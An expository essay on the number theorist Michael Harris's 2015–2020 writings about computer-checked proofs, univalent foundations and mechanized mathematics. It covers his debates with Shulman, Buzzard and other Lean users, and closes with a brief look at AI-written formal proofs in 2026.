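# Michael Harris on computer proof and mechanized mathematics, 2015–2020

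## Harris's writings of the period and the technology they discuss

Michael Harris is a number theorist at Columbia University who has written at length about what mathematicians do and why. Between 2015 and early 2021, much of that writing concerned what he calls the mechanization of mathematics, which is the effort to have machines check proofs, find them, or choose which mathematics to pursue. By then, computers could check a few famous proofs line by line. Some mathematicians had begun to predict that every proof would one day need such a check, and a few predicted that machines would take over the research as well. Harris questioned the view of mathematics behind both predictions in blog posts, a magazine column, lecture slides and talks. Several mathematicians and philosophers responded to him.

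Harris took his doctorate at Harvard in 1977 under Barry Mazur and held positions at Brandeis University and Université Paris-Diderot before Columbia, according to the Helix Center's speaker profile, *Michael Harris*. With Richard Taylor he proved the local Langlands conjecture for the general linear group in characteristic 0. The philosopher David Corfield (2015) counts this result among Harris's main successes in *Mathematics Without Apologies*, a notice named after Harris's book. For a "p-adic" number system, the conjecture matches data from the symmetries of polynomial equations with data from groups of matrices. Harris and Taylor shared the Clay Research Award in 2007.

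### The book and the blog

Princeton University Press published Harris's *Mathematics without Apologies* in January 2015. In the book, Harris asks why anyone does pure mathematics and criticizes the answers mathematicians usually give in public, that they do it for truth, beauty or practical use. Avner Ash, a fellow number theorist reviewing the book for Harvard Magazine, reports that Harris flatly denies that either beauty or utility can be a pure mathematician's basic motive. Harris's own answer is the pleasure of working within a tradition he describes as a "relaxed field", an activity free of the normal pressures of material gain and productivity.

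The "Golden Goose" argument holds that the public should pay for pure mathematics because it will eventually bring practical benefits. Harris replies that such benefits have very little to do with what pure mathematicians are after. Even the hostile *Review of Mathematics without Apologies*, on New York University's computer science site, accepts this. It objects instead to his argument from creative pleasure, on the grounds that historians and philosophers enjoy their work too, so pleasure gives a government no reason to spend more on mathematics than on the humanities. In 2015 the mathematics division of the US National Science Foundation alone had $224 million, while the entire National Endowment for the Humanities had $167.5 million. The objection is fair, and it also bears on mechanization, because people who value doing mathematics for its own sake still have to persuade others to pay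 people to do it.

Harris himself compared the two subjects in 2021. He thought that people who call mathematics useful seldom examine the point of view from which an application counts as useful, and that those who call mechanization "progress" also leave out the point of view from which it counts as progress.

The blog started when the book came out and shared its title. By 2016 it ran to about 120,000 words, and Harris announced that it had reached its natural end. He kept posting, however, and had added some 40,000 words by 2021. Much of the blog's interest lay in the comments, where mathematicians who disagreed with him argued at length. In April 2015, Emily Riehl (2015) pointed readers of the group blog The n-Category Café to one such discussion in her post *Breakfast at the n-Category Café*, and within a month the discussion had spread to the comments on later posts.

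His interest in the subject is older than the book. A chapter with the title "Do Androids Prove Theorems in Their Sleep?" appeared in 2012 in Thales and Friends' *Circles Disturbed*, a collection on mathematics and narrative. The main texts and events from 2015 onward are these:

- **January 2015:** *Mathematics without Apologies*, the book.
- **23 March 2015:** "Mathematicians of the Future?", an article in Slate, which Harris's page for *Mathematics without Apologies* lists as related to the book.
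- **13 May 2015:** a blog post with "univalent-foundations-no-comment" in its address, known through a link in *Set Theory, Type Theory, HoTT, Univalent Foundations* (2015), an entry on another mathematics blog.
- **3 June 2019:** a column on Fermat's Last Theorem, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem Doesn't Need to Be Enhanced* (2019).
- **5 October 2019:** "Mechanization of Math", a Helix Center roundtable with Thomas Hales, which van Doorn (2019), in *Mechanization Roundtable*, announced to users of the proof software Lean.
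- **About September 2020:** a blog post on an interview he had given to Quanta, known through what he quoted from it in *Replies to my fan mail* (2022).
- **Autumn 2020:** course slides, among them Harris's *Mechanical Mathematicians* (week 7) and *Can mathematics be done by machine?* (week 9).
- **28 January 2021:** slides for a talk, *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?* (2021).

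A good part of Harris's writing from this period consists of lecture slides. He often puts a quotation next to a question and leaves the connection to be explained in the lecture, so some of his arguments survive only in outline.

### Formal proofs

A published proof is mostly prose, and its author skips whatever a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof spells out every step as a list of lines in a fixed symbolic language, where each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. On this definition, a theorem is the formula on the last line. In the 2021 talk, Harris calls such a proof "Leibnizian", after Gottfried Leibniz, who in the seventeenth century proposed a symbolic language for all rational thought and a mechanical method for testing what people wrote in it.

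To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician would write 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) and stop. A formal proof also spells out that a whole number is even when it equals 2·k for some whole number k. Translated back into English, the formal proof runs roughly as follows.

1. m is even (assumption).
2. n is even (assumption).
3. m = 2·a for some whole number a (line 1 and the definition of "even").
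4. n = 2·b for some whole number b (line 2 and the definition).
5. m + n = 2·a + 2·b (lines 3 and 4, by substitution).
6. 2·a + 2·b = 2·(a + b) (distributive law).
7. m + n = 2·(a + b) (lines 5 and 6).
8. There is a whole number c with m + n = 2·c (line 7, taking c to be a + b).
9. m + n is even (line 8 and the definition).

Even this is abbreviated. The distributive law in line 6 must be an axiom or have its own formal proof, and so must anything that proof relies on. Rewriting an ordinary proof this way, so that a computer can check every step, is called formalization or formal verification.

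Harris's week 9 slides include a joke about the gap between informal and formal proof. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, is feeding a proof to a computer and remarks that the polynomial X has degree 1. The computer replies, in the manner of HAL in *2001*, that it is afraid it doesn't see that. The joke makes fun of the computer, but such an objection can be valid. The remark is false over a degenerate number system in which 0 and 1 are the same element, because X is then just zero. Mathematicians rule out this case without noticing, but someone writing a formal proof has to exclude it explicitly.

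### Proof assistants and theorem provers

Hardly anyone writes formal proofs by hand. A proof assistant is software, such as Coq or Lean, in which a person writes a formal proof and the computer checks it. The user, who usually has a proof in mind already, states the theorem and gives short commands. The software fills in the small steps and lists what remains to be shown. A compact piece of code called the kernel checks every inference, so only the kernel has to be trusted. A bug in the rest of the software may waste the user's time, but it should not let an invalid proof through.

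That running list of goals can be a real help, as the mathematician Mike Shulman (2015), in *What's so HoTT about Formalization?*, explained using proof by induction. To prove a statement P(n) for every whole number n from 0 upward, it is enough to prove P(0) and to prove that P(n + 1) follows from P(n). Suppose the statement is "n² + n is even". The user asks for induction, and the software works out what P is and returns two goals:

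- 0² + 0 is even;
- if n² + n is even, then (n + 1)² + (n + 1) is even.

The base case is immediate, since 0 = 2·0. For the inductive step, some algebra turns (n + 1)² + (n + 1) into (n² + n) + 2·(n + 1). Both terms are even, so the user can finish by citing the library's theorem that a sum of even numbers is even. Formalizers put so much work into libraries because once a theorem is in one, nobody has to formalize it again.

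Professional mathematicians do the bookkeeping for an induction like this one in their heads. Shulman pointed out that this is harder in some subjects. In homotopy type theory, which interprets type theory geometrically in terms of shapes and paths, a single induction can leave four, six, ten or more statements to prove, with further inductions nested inside them, and working out on paper what they are takes substantial time. He also acknowledged that proof assistants were often hard to use, and that learning one took so long that he kept insisting people could do homotopy type theory perfectly well without a computer.

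Type theory is the logical framework of many proof assistants, including Coq and Lean. It gives every object a type, such as "whole number" or "function from whole numbers to whole numbers", so the software can reject an expression that applies a function to the wrong type of object. Set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, has no such built-in types. In the spring of 2015, Harris and his readers were arguing about univalent foundations, Vladimir Voevodsky's program to rebuild mathematics on type theory in a form suited to computer checking.

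An automated theorem prover gets less help. It receives axioms and a statement and searches for a proof by itself. For the sum of two even numbers, it would have to find the choice of a + b in line 8. That is fairly easy, but in harder problems the number of possible next lines grows quickly, and most of them don't lead to a proof. Searches of this general kind could still settle open questions. Ronald Graham had asked whether one can color the positive integers red and blue so that no three numbers of the same color satisfy a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek tackled the problem with a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for a way to make a large logical formula true. The solver found such a coloring for the numbers up to 7,824 and showed that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof that none exists filled 200 terabytes, and the three published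 a 68-gigabyte certificate from which others could reconstruct it.

Harris uses "mechanization" for both proof assistants and theorem provers. The demand that mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs concerns proof assistants, while the forecast that machines will replace mathematicians depends on something much closer to a theorem prover, and far better than any that existed when he was writing.

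### What computers had checked by 2015

The idea of having a computer check proofs is nearly as old as computer science. In the 2021 talk Harris quotes John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, who proposed in 1962 that programmers should prove their programs correct instead of debugging them, and have another program check the proof. By the 1990s an active community was working on the border between mathematics and computer science, but most mathematicians could ignore it. Formalization became harder to ignore because of theorems whose proofs were either very long or partly computational.

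The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions share a color. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check that each of 1,936 maps had a certain property. Human readers could not check the proof by hand. Georges Gonthier later led a formalization in Coq that covered both the reasoning and the computation.

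Gonthier's next large project was to formalize a long proof of a theorem that nobody doubted. Walter Feit and John Thompson's 1963 proof of the odd-order theorem took 255 journal pages. The theorem states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is "solvable", meaning built up in stages from commutative groups. In 2012 Gonthier and thirteen co-authors announced that they had formalized the whole proof after six years of work. The formalization has about 150,000 lines of Coq, with 4,000 definitions and 13,000 lemmas and theorems. That is nearly 600 lines for each page of the original, although the count includes reusable libraries for group theory, linear algebra and representation theory. The team found small gaps and misstatements in the texts it had followed, and the repairs were routine.

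The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the obvious one in nested hexagonal layers. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on a computer to enumerate certain graphs and verify hundreds of inequalities. He submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, which appointed a team of referees. They took more than four years to start work in earnest, and warned that they did not have the resources to review and vouch for the code. Hales, dissatisfied, set out to produce a formal proof in which a computer would check every calculation and every inference. He named the project Flyspeck, after a word that means "to examine closely" and contains the initials of "formal", "proof" and "Kepler". He and his collaborators finished it in August 2014, mostly using a proof assistant called HOL Light.

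Harris dates the acceptance of formal verification in mainstream mathematics from Flyspeck and describes the other two formalizations as later successes. The odd-order project finished two years before Flyspeck, so he presumably means the start of Hales's project. His choice still makes sense because Kepler is the case in which formalization did something the referees had said they could not do, although the *Annals* had published Hales's proof long before the formal version was complete. In all three cases, people first found the proof, with or without computers, and then used a proof assistant to check it.

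### The move to Silicon Reckoner

In 2021 Harris started a newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, because he wanted to stop refighting the controversies over his book and to work his scattered notes on mechanization into something like a coherent thesis. In *Replies to my fan mail*, written in early 2022, he said his main motive was to keep his prose in practice by writing about 3,000 words every two weeks, and his second was to correct a caricature of mathematics that he found common among humanities scholars. He added that he had started sooner than planned because he was impatient to publish an essay after Quanta turned down an earlier version.

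## Univalent foundations and whether proofs should have to be checked by computer

When Harris's book came out, Vladimir Voevodsky of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who had won a Fields Medal in 2002, was the most prominent mathematician calling for computer-checked proofs. In his lecture slides *Univalent Foundations* (2014), he traced his interest in the subject to mistakes in his own papers.

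In 1992–93 Voevodsky wrote a paper that became part of the groundwork for motivic cohomology, a theory that attaches algebraic invariants to the solution sets of polynomial equations. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work. In 1999–2000 he lectured on the material while his colleague Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma, as stated, could not be saved. He found a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications, and the corrected argument was published in 2006. "This story got me scared," he wrote. He thought the mistake had gone unnoticed because mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when they trust its author and it resembles arguments known to be correct.

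Another of his errors lasted longer. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to the main result of a paper that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published in 1989. Simpson could not say where their proof went wrong, and Voevodsky believed the proof until the autumn of 2013. Other researchers had doubts and stopped using the result, but nobody challenged the two authors on it. Both cases show how long an error can survive when readers rely on an author's reputation, though no false theorem invalidated a body of later work in either case.

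By then Voevodsky was planning work in higher-dimensional mathematics, where arguments would be longer and harder to read, and he did not know who would catch his mistakes. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations* reports his estimate that a mathematician's work is 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification. He decided that computers had to take over some of the verification. Around 2000 he looked for a practical proof assistant and found none. He blamed the foundations of mathematics, which he thought worked well enough as a standard of consistency but not as a language for everyday work.

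### What univalence says

Set theory builds every mathematical object out of sets, and the result depends on the choice of sets. One system consists of the numbers 0 and 1 with an addition in which 1 + 1 = 0, and another consists of the numbers 1 and −1 with ordinary multiplication. Matching 0 with 1, and 1 with −1, turns every calculation in the first system into a calculation in the second. For example, 1 + 1 = 0 becomes (−1)·(−1) = 1. Mathematicians call the two systems isomorphic and speak of "the" group with two elements. In set theory they remain different objects, and the statement "0 is an element of G" is true of the first and false of the second. Shulman (2021) used such statements to explain why set theory does not literally respect isomorphism.

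Type theory treats an equation as a type whose elements are the proofs of the equation. Voevodsky's univalence axiom specifies what those proofs are when the equation is between two types A and B. In symbols it reads

(A = B) ≃ (A ≃ B),

where ≃ stands for equivalence. Proofs that A equals B therefore correspond exactly to equivalences between A and B. When A and B are sets, as Grayson (2017), in *An introduction to univalent foundations for mathematicians*, explains, an equivalence is a bijection, a pairing that leaves nothing over on either side. For groups, the axiom implies that equality amounts to isomorphism, so the two systems above are equal as groups, and any theorem about one is a theorem about the other.

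There can be more than one such proof. Quanta Magazine's *Will Computers Redefine the Roots of Math?* (2015) gives the example of two apples and two oranges, which can be paired off in two ways. Under univalence, each pairing gives a different proof that the set of apples equals the set of oranges. The two groups above have only one such proof, because an isomorphism must match 0, which changes nothing when added, with 1, which changes nothing when multiplied.

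The axiom contradicts ordinary set theory, in which two sets are equal only if they have the same elements. But Awodey (2014), in *Structuralism, Invariance, and Univalence*, describes it as capturing mathematicians' informal habit of treating isomorphic objects as the same.

### A foundation, a checker and a search

Voevodsky presented univalent foundations and computer proof checking as one program, and in 2015 many people thought they were inseparable. Some also assumed that both would lead to machines that find proofs by themselves. Shulman spent much of that spring distinguishing between these ideas.

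A foundation is a set of rules and basic concepts into which one can translate the rest of mathematics. People can use a foundation without a computer, and a computer can check proofs written in any foundation. Shulman pointed to the Mizar project, which had formalized a huge amount of mathematics in a system close to ordinary set theory. He also wrote that homotopy type theory has very little to do with searching for proofs, which is different from checking them.

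Gonthier and Hales had by then completed their large formalizations without univalence, which supports him. Lean, which later attracted number theorists such as Buzzard, treats any two proofs of the same equation as identical, so Lean in its current form is incompatible with the axiom. Voevodsky had called the old foundations the roadblock that kept computer verification from becoming practical, and for most of mathematics that now looks wrong. In June 2015 Shulman made a more modest claim, that univalence would be a significant but incremental improvement, not a "game changer". It would automate some of the steps from an object to an isomorphic one, which human readers take without comment but which have to be spelled out for a proof assistant.

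According to Quanta Magazine, Harris was impressed by the mathematics around univalence but skeptical of a world in which all mathematicians formalize their work and check it on a computer. He could see why this would excite logicians and computer scientists, but he thought mathematicians "are looking for something else."

### The exchange of spring 2015

The discussion that Emily Riehl had advertised at the end of April grew heated in May, after Harris's post on univalent foundations. On 18 May Shulman moved part of it to The n-Category Café. Shulman (2015), in *The Revolution Will Not Be Formalized*, wrote that the argument on Harris's blog had shown him how much confusion there was about formalization, and that talk of a "revolution" by prominent people had not helped. He then made three forecasts:

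1. Computer-verified proof would become more common and more important.
2. It would be a long time before all mathematics was computer-verified, if that ever happened. His guess was about 100 years.
3. If it did happen, it would be nothing to worry about.

He based the first forecast on long or partly computational proofs, which he expected to become more common. Mathematicians have trouble convincing anyone by hand that such proofs are correct. The second came from his own experience that verifying a proof by computer usually took much more work than writing it on paper. For an ordinary proof that any colleague could follow, he doubted that the benefit was worth the long hours. He made the third because he saw verification as a supplement to ordinary reasoning and trusted mathematicians to keep explaining their proofs to one another.

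A week later he found a passage in Harris's book that he thought summed up the confusion. Harris quotes the American Mathematical Society's advice to authors to omit any routine computation, meaning one that uses no unexpected trick, and to give only the starting point, the procedure and the outcome. Harris argues that if Voevodsky had his way, the society would have to reverse this policy and make authors include every routine computation to satisfy an "expert system gatekeeper" that cannot tell a trick from a routine step. Mathematicians' mixed feelings about tricks would then turn out to have been a passing feature of "the mathematics of the human period".

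Shulman replied that almost none of this was true, though he thought the mistake forgivable in someone who had not seen how verification works. Only the computer's version needs the routine lines. In the earlier example of two even numbers, the journal would still print 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), and the nine-line version would go in a separate file. An author can produce both from one source. In a format called literate Agda, one command removes the prose for the computer and another removes the dull computations for the reader. Luc Pellissier, another commenter, hoped that separating the two versions would free the article to convey ideas.

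This answers the objection as Harris put it, since the printed paper need not change. But somebody still has to write the other file, and Harris could still object to that labor until software can do more of it. Shulman accepted that the file had to be written, and expected software to take over the routine steps, which are the easiest to automate. In one of his research areas he kept having to show that certain square diagrams had a technical property, and the proofs rarely taught him anything, so he had already written a program that tested some of the squares and produced a verified certificate. He also thought that mathematicians would not adopt proof assistants widely until this sort of automation was good.

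The discussion also covered whether routine steps are worth checking. A commenter who signed as Gershom B. suggested that these steps are the most likely to be wrong. Shulman began to answer that an error in a routine computation seldom matters, because everyone knows what the answer should be. Then he remembered that people in other fields often compute things without knowing the answer in advance, and that a wrong answer there can lead to a false theorem. A related kind of mistake frightened Voevodsky. It was in an argument that readers skipped over because it looked familiar.

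Gershom B. had a different objection to Harris, whose book presents mathematics as a kind of play. He wrote that programming and computer science are "extremely playful disciplines" too. Harris answered in August 2021, in a passage he repeats in *Replies to my fan mail*. He was sure that Gershom B. was right, and he had heard from reliable people that formalizing mathematics was good fun. He explained that he was criticizing the rhetoric around mechanization, not the experience of the people doing it, and he wondered whether the machines would ever find proof verification playful. Harris thus gives up any suggestion that formalizing is inherently drudgery, but he can still object to making everyone do it, since work that one person enjoys can be a burden when a journal demands it of another.

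In 2015, people on the blog also disputed what homotopy type theory was good for, if anything, a question separate from computer checking. One proposed answer was that it could serve as a language for higher category theory, the study of objects, the maps between them, the maps between those maps, and so on. Chris Kapulkin wanted to make that claim precise without taking sides. His *Internal Languages of Higher Categories* (2015) surveyed what was known and credited Harris's "somewhat provocative posts" with prompting the talk. In *Internal Languages of Higher Categories II* (2017), he reported progress on conjectures he had not expected anyone to prove in the foreseeable future.

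### Permission, referees and LaTeX

In 2015 Harris mostly asked whether mathematicians wanted computer checking, but by January 2021 he was asking who might impose it. His talk that month, *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*, opens with colleagues who were "cheerfully predicting" that machine verification would become obligatory. The alternative to unaccompanied mathematics, he says, is mathematics with "a mechanical seal of approval". Harris thinks the underlying question is ethical, although people usually discuss verification in terms of truth. He thinks the word "permitted" also raises questions of authority and power.

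Some mathematicians looked forward to computer checking because it could help with refereeing. Grayson, a friend and collaborator of Voevodsky's, hoped that formalization would relieve referees of the "tedious chore" of checking details, so they could concentrate on importance, originality and clarity. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist at Cambridge, told Quanta in 2020 that he could imagine journals routinely requiring papers to pass an automatic checker before acceptance. Harris's autumn 2020 slides, *Can mathematics be done by machine?*, put Grayson's hope under the heading "Humans get bored", in an ironic list of six reasons not to trust humans with mathematics.

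In the talk he raises a more serious worry, that if a machine does the checking, perhaps nobody but the author will need to understand the proof. Grayson's paper contains a partial answer. He expected software to help readers too, by letting them ask for more detail at any step, right down to the axioms, which no printed book allows. That would help anyone who wanted to understand a proof, but it would not give a busy referee a reason to try. At present, the duty to check is one of the few things that make a stranger read a proof closely.

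Both Harris and Shulman compare compulsory computer checking to LaTeX, the typesetting system in which mathematicians now write their papers. Shulman thought that once enough authors were verifying their own results, journals might start to require it, as many had come to require LaTeX. The change would feel gradual and natural, even if historians later called it a revolution. Harris points out that before word processing, professional technical typists prepared manuscripts. Then their job disappeared and mathematicians had to do the typesetting themselves, which he labels "deskilling" and "speed-up". He says publishers seem to have made the decision and the leaders of the profession went along with it.

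Grayson's account of the same history supports Shulman's view. According to Grayson, mathematicians took up TeX, the program underneath LaTeX, from the 1980s on because they felt more successful with it, and he expected formalization to spread in the same way or not at all. If that is right, the publishers' requirement came after most authors had already chosen TeX. Harris offers no evidence that the requirement came first, though he fairly hedges his claim with "seems". Harris is right that the work moved to authors, but "deskilling" fits less well, since the typists lost their trade while mathematicians learned a new skill. The word suits refereeing better, because people who stopped checking proofs might well get worse at it.

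The comparison with LaTeX is also weaker than either of them suggests. LaTeX will typeset a false theorem, whereas a proof assistant rejects an argument until its author has filled every gap. A LaTeX paper can also cite works that were not written in LaTeX, but a formal proof needs formal versions of the results it relies on, as Grayson points out. A general requirement to formalize proofs would therefore be hardest on fields with small libraries of formal proofs. Harris accepted part of this in 2022. He still thought a "formalization diktat" would be as irrelevant to the content of mathematics as the LaTeX rule, but considerably more disruptive to the train of thought.

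Harris also compares mathematics with medicine. If software becomes better than radiologists at recognizing tumors, practicing without it may come to count as malpractice, and he asks whether this applies to mathematics. It hardly applies to most pure mathematics, because a missed tumor harms a patient, while a false lemma in motivic cohomology mainly wastes other mathematicians' time. That is a good reason to encourage computer checking but a much weaker reason to require it.

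### Formal proofs in 2026

The first of Shulman's forecasts has clearly come true eleven years later. AI systems now write formal proofs of research-level theorems. By mid-2026 the company Math Inc. had used AI to formalize work by the Fields medalist Maryna Viazovska in about 200,000 lines of Lean, which is longer than Gonthier's formal proof of the odd-order theorem. One recent research paper cites two Lean formalizations, one generated with OpenAI's Codex and the other with Math Inc.'s system Gauss.

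There is still no sign that mathematics journals in general require formal proofs, but Shulman's guess of 100 years for universal checking now looks much too long. He based it on how hard proof assistants were for people to use, and he deliberately set automatic proof-finding aside as a separate subject. That distinction was sound and cleared up much of the confusion in 2015, but it also obscured the development that mattered most for his forecast. Software that can search for the missing steps removes much of the labor that checking used to require.

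Shulman warned in 2015 that a referee would still have to check that the formal version proves what the paper claims. If someone formalizing the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even mistakenly defined "even" so that every whole number counted, the computer would accept a proof, but the result would be worthless. Such a mistake could be hard to spot in 200,000 lines that no person has reviewed, although a reader only has to check the final statement and the definitions it depends on.

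His third forecast, that there would be nothing to worry about, has proved the least accurate. Contributors to mathlib, Lean's shared library, had been working on the Viazovska formalization for years when Math Inc. joined in. The company drew on their work, went silent, and then announced a finished proof. The mathlib community was angry. Its members now had a huge body of code that was unfit for the library as it stood, and anyone who cleaned it up would get little credit. Harris had publishers in mind when he asked in 2021 who decides how mathematicians work, but in this case a technology company decided.

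## What a proof contains besides its logical steps

When a computer accepts a formal proof, it confirms that every line follows from earlier ones. Harris thinks a good proof also contains something that this check doesn't cover. He made the argument in "Do Androids Prove Theorems in Their Sleep?", his 2012 essay in *Circles Disturbed*, and put long extracts from it into his slides in autumn 2020. In *Harris interviewed by Plotnitsky* (Harris and Plotnitsky, 2007), five years before the essay came out, he explained that its android is a fictional automated theorem prover, "a realization of a logician's dream of mathematics".

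### The key idea

The essay is about a dream that the topologist Robert Thomason had while trying to prove a theorem in K-theory, which attaches algebraic invariants to geometric spaces. In the dream, his dead friend Tom Trobaugh told him that "perfect complexes" extend just as "coherent sheaves" do. Both are kinds of algebraic data spread over a space. Data on one part of the space extend if they come from data on the whole space.

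As a simpler example, the function x² on the positive numbers extends continuously to zero, but 1/x does not, because it grows without limit as x approaches zero. Mathematicians call a reason of this kind an obstruction.

Thomason knew that Trobaugh's statement was false, since he had already tried that route and given it up. The dream led him to work out exactly why it failed, and once he identified the obstruction he could complete the proof. He named Trobaugh as co-author. Harris found the story in 1991 while trying to understand the paper, and a friend who worked in K-theory confirmed that the dream had been about the key point.

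Harris calls such a point the key idea. It shows why the theorem is true, while the other steps help to show that it is true. In the nine-line proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, most readers would pick line 6, which factors 2 out of the sum, but a proof checker treats that line exactly like line 1. The historian Stephanie Dick, whose 2015 dissertation Harris quotes in *Can mathematics be done by machine?*, summarizes his argument as saying that every step is the same to a computer, which cannot find the key one unless a person directs it. She writes that, on Harris's view, the possibility of automated theorem proving rests on the belief that "nothing really happens when a theorem is proved".

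This is accurate for proof checkers but less convincing for programs that search for proofs. Such a program typically adds the negation of the theorem to the axioms and applies logical rules until it reaches a contradiction. Harris compared this to a robot vacuum cleaner, which eventually covers the floor without any key idea. But he admitted that he could not say how Trobaugh's intuition differs from such a search.

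In the interview he described how an android might retrace Thomason's path. It could measure how far each position was from the goal and calculate that a direction it had abandoned was the closest. Harris replied that a person goes back because the old direction appears in a new light. That may be true of Thomason, but we can't use it to tell whether a machine has done the same. Harris did not rule out programming computers to deal with obstructions, "but in that case the androids start to think like we do".

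He also thinks a proof has a narrative. In a conversation with Plotnitsky about how mathematicians write papers, Harris said that in his experience papers consist of a few fundamental ideas and a great deal of filler. An author needs a story in mind to avoid getting lost in the filler. In the essay, Harris looks for the story in the verbs. Trobaugh's sentence contains verbs such as "shows" and "extends", whereas a logical formula needs none. He suggests that a logical argument deserves to be called mathematics only when it fits into a narrative.

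The verbs are weak evidence, because a formal definition can, without losing any of the logic, replace "extends" with the statement that a certain object exists. The remark about filler is stronger evidence, because a reader can follow every line of a long proof and still have no idea where the argument is going.

### Jane Austen in translation

Harris gives another version of the argument in his 2020 slides, where the first of his ironic reasons not to trust humans with mathematics is that they are sentimental. He ran the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* through Google Translate. Austen writes that everyone knows a single man with a good fortune must want a wife. After three translations through Arabic, the man was merely lucky, and after two through Chinese, the result was "A lucky man must lack a wife." Harris asks whether a proof only verifies that a proposition is true, in which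 case it can be translated without ambiguity, or whether it contains more than its deductions, as Austen's sentence contains more than its literal meaning.

The experiment doesn't test this. The software translated "fortune" as luck, so it lost part of the literal meaning as well as the irony, and a checker would usually reject a formal proof with a comparable error. Harris needs a translation that gets the literal meaning exactly right but still misses the joke, which is that the families with unmarried daughters are the ones who want something. The nine-line proof is a fair example because it includes every logical step but doesn't show that line 6 matters.

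### The 2019 column on Fermat's Last Theorem

Within a few days in 2017, two logicians told Harris about ways to enhance the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and about colleagues who were surprised that number theorists didn't care. One, a computer scientist, hoped for a machine-checked version. The other was a set theorist. Set theorists have their own reason to examine the proof, because many of its steps appear to go beyond the usual axioms. Harris answered both in his column for Quanta Magazine.

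The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Fermat himself settled n = 4, which leaves only odd prime exponents p. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. It had a gap, which he and Richard Taylor repaired a year later. The proof supposes that a solution exists and derives a contradiction:

1. **A solution.** Suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ.
2. **An elliptic curve.** In 1985 Gerhard Frey pointed out that these numbers give a cubic equation, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), with properties that number theorists expected to be impossible.
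3. **A Galois representation.** The curve comes with an infinite family of further equations. The representation uses matrices to record the symmetries of their solutions.
4. **A modular form.** This is a highly symmetric function, which Harris describes as a two-dimensional relative of sine and cosine. The modularity conjecture predicted that the representation in step 3 always comes from one.
5. **A contradiction.** Ken Ribet showed that, for Frey's curve, there would then be another modular form, of weight 2 and level 2. Weight and level are numbers that describe a form's symmetry, and a calculation shows that no form of the required kind has these two values. So the solution in step 1 cannot exist.

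Wiles supplied the argument that leads from step 3 to step 4. Harris says that anyone who wants to verify the published version of that argument is aiming too low, because number theorists soon went beyond it. Wiles had proved only enough of the modularity conjecture to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and four mathematicians completed the proof of the conjecture a few years later. In the autumn of 2016, ten mathematicians met in Princeton and proved a connection between elliptic curves and modular forms in a new setting.

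All ten had studied Wiles's proof, and each had come to it by a different route. Harris is sure that, if asked to write it out as a sequence of deductions, they would have produced ten different versions. Each would have called their own version Wiles's proof, and Harris thinks they would all have been right. He concludes that the published proof is the starting point of an "open-ended dialogue", not a self-contained artifact.

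Harris is only predicting what the ten would write, but the prediction is plausible, and if he is right, "Wiles's proof" does not refer to a single list of formulas. Such a list would still be useful, because a formal version of any one of the ten would establish the theorem. The 1993 argument had the same five steps and most of the same ideas but was not yet a proof, which shows that an outline and good ideas are not enough.

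### Replies from Lean users

Barton (2019), in *quanta article*, shared the column with Lean users on the day it appeared. Johan Commelin, one of those users, asked Harris, "can't we have both?", meaning a certified, self-contained artifact and a starting point for dialogue. Nothing in the column rules this out, since Harris argues that number theorists don't need a formal proof but doesn't argue that having one would do any harm.

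Kevin Buzzard confirmed on the same thread that they were not interested. He had asked many number theorists, including Taylor, whether they would like to see a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and all were completely indifferent. He had also asked many of them, including Wiles, whether they understood the whole existing proof, and they all said no.

Buzzard's worry about this concerns the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. Wiles's method shows that a representation is modular by starting from a related one that is already known to be modular, and the Langlands–Tunnell theorem provides that starting point. According to Harris's slides, it is the only step in the proof that Buzzard does not thoroughly understand, and Wiles took it on faith because experts had checked it. Buzzard has little doubt that the experts follow the argument. He asks whether people who found and translated the mathematical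 literature after a nuclear war could put together a full proof, or whether some of the arguments are merely "known to the experts".

If a paper is not self-contained, the missing parts are in people's heads and can disappear with them. This is a serious problem for Harris's account of proof as a dialogue, because a dialogue needs living participants.

Harris debated Buzzard and Patrick Massot, another Lean user, at a seminar in Paris on 20 June 2019. Nobody recorded the debate, but Buzzard described it the next morning on the thread that Barton had started. Buzzard had told the audience that mathematics was full of holes, and a historian replied that it always had been. They discussed whether anyone could measure if things were getting worse, which is hard because new techniques can change the size of an old gap. Massot argued that thinking the way Lean requires improves one's proofs. According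 to Buzzard, Harris argued that his own papers were just stories or dialogues and that he was not claiming to prove anything. If Harris meant this literally, he went much further than in the column, and the claim is odd coming from someone who, with Taylor, proved the local Langlands conjecture for the general linear group.

That September, Vice published an article headlined "Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong". In a comment on the page for the Helix Center's *Mechanization of Math* (2019), Buzzard wrote that the quotation came from his remarks about the Paris discussion and that the article had taken it out of context.

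### Avigad and the standard view

In 2020, Jeremy Avigad, a logician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended the standard view of proof, under which an informal statement is a theorem exactly when its formal counterpart has a formal proof. He claims that judging a proof correct is, in effect, judging that a formal proof exists, though he does not suppose that mathematicians consciously think this way. He also claims that a mathematician's habits of mind are reliable to the extent that they track whether a formal proof exists. Harris quotes the passage in his January 2021 talk and calls it "militant but poorly substantiated".

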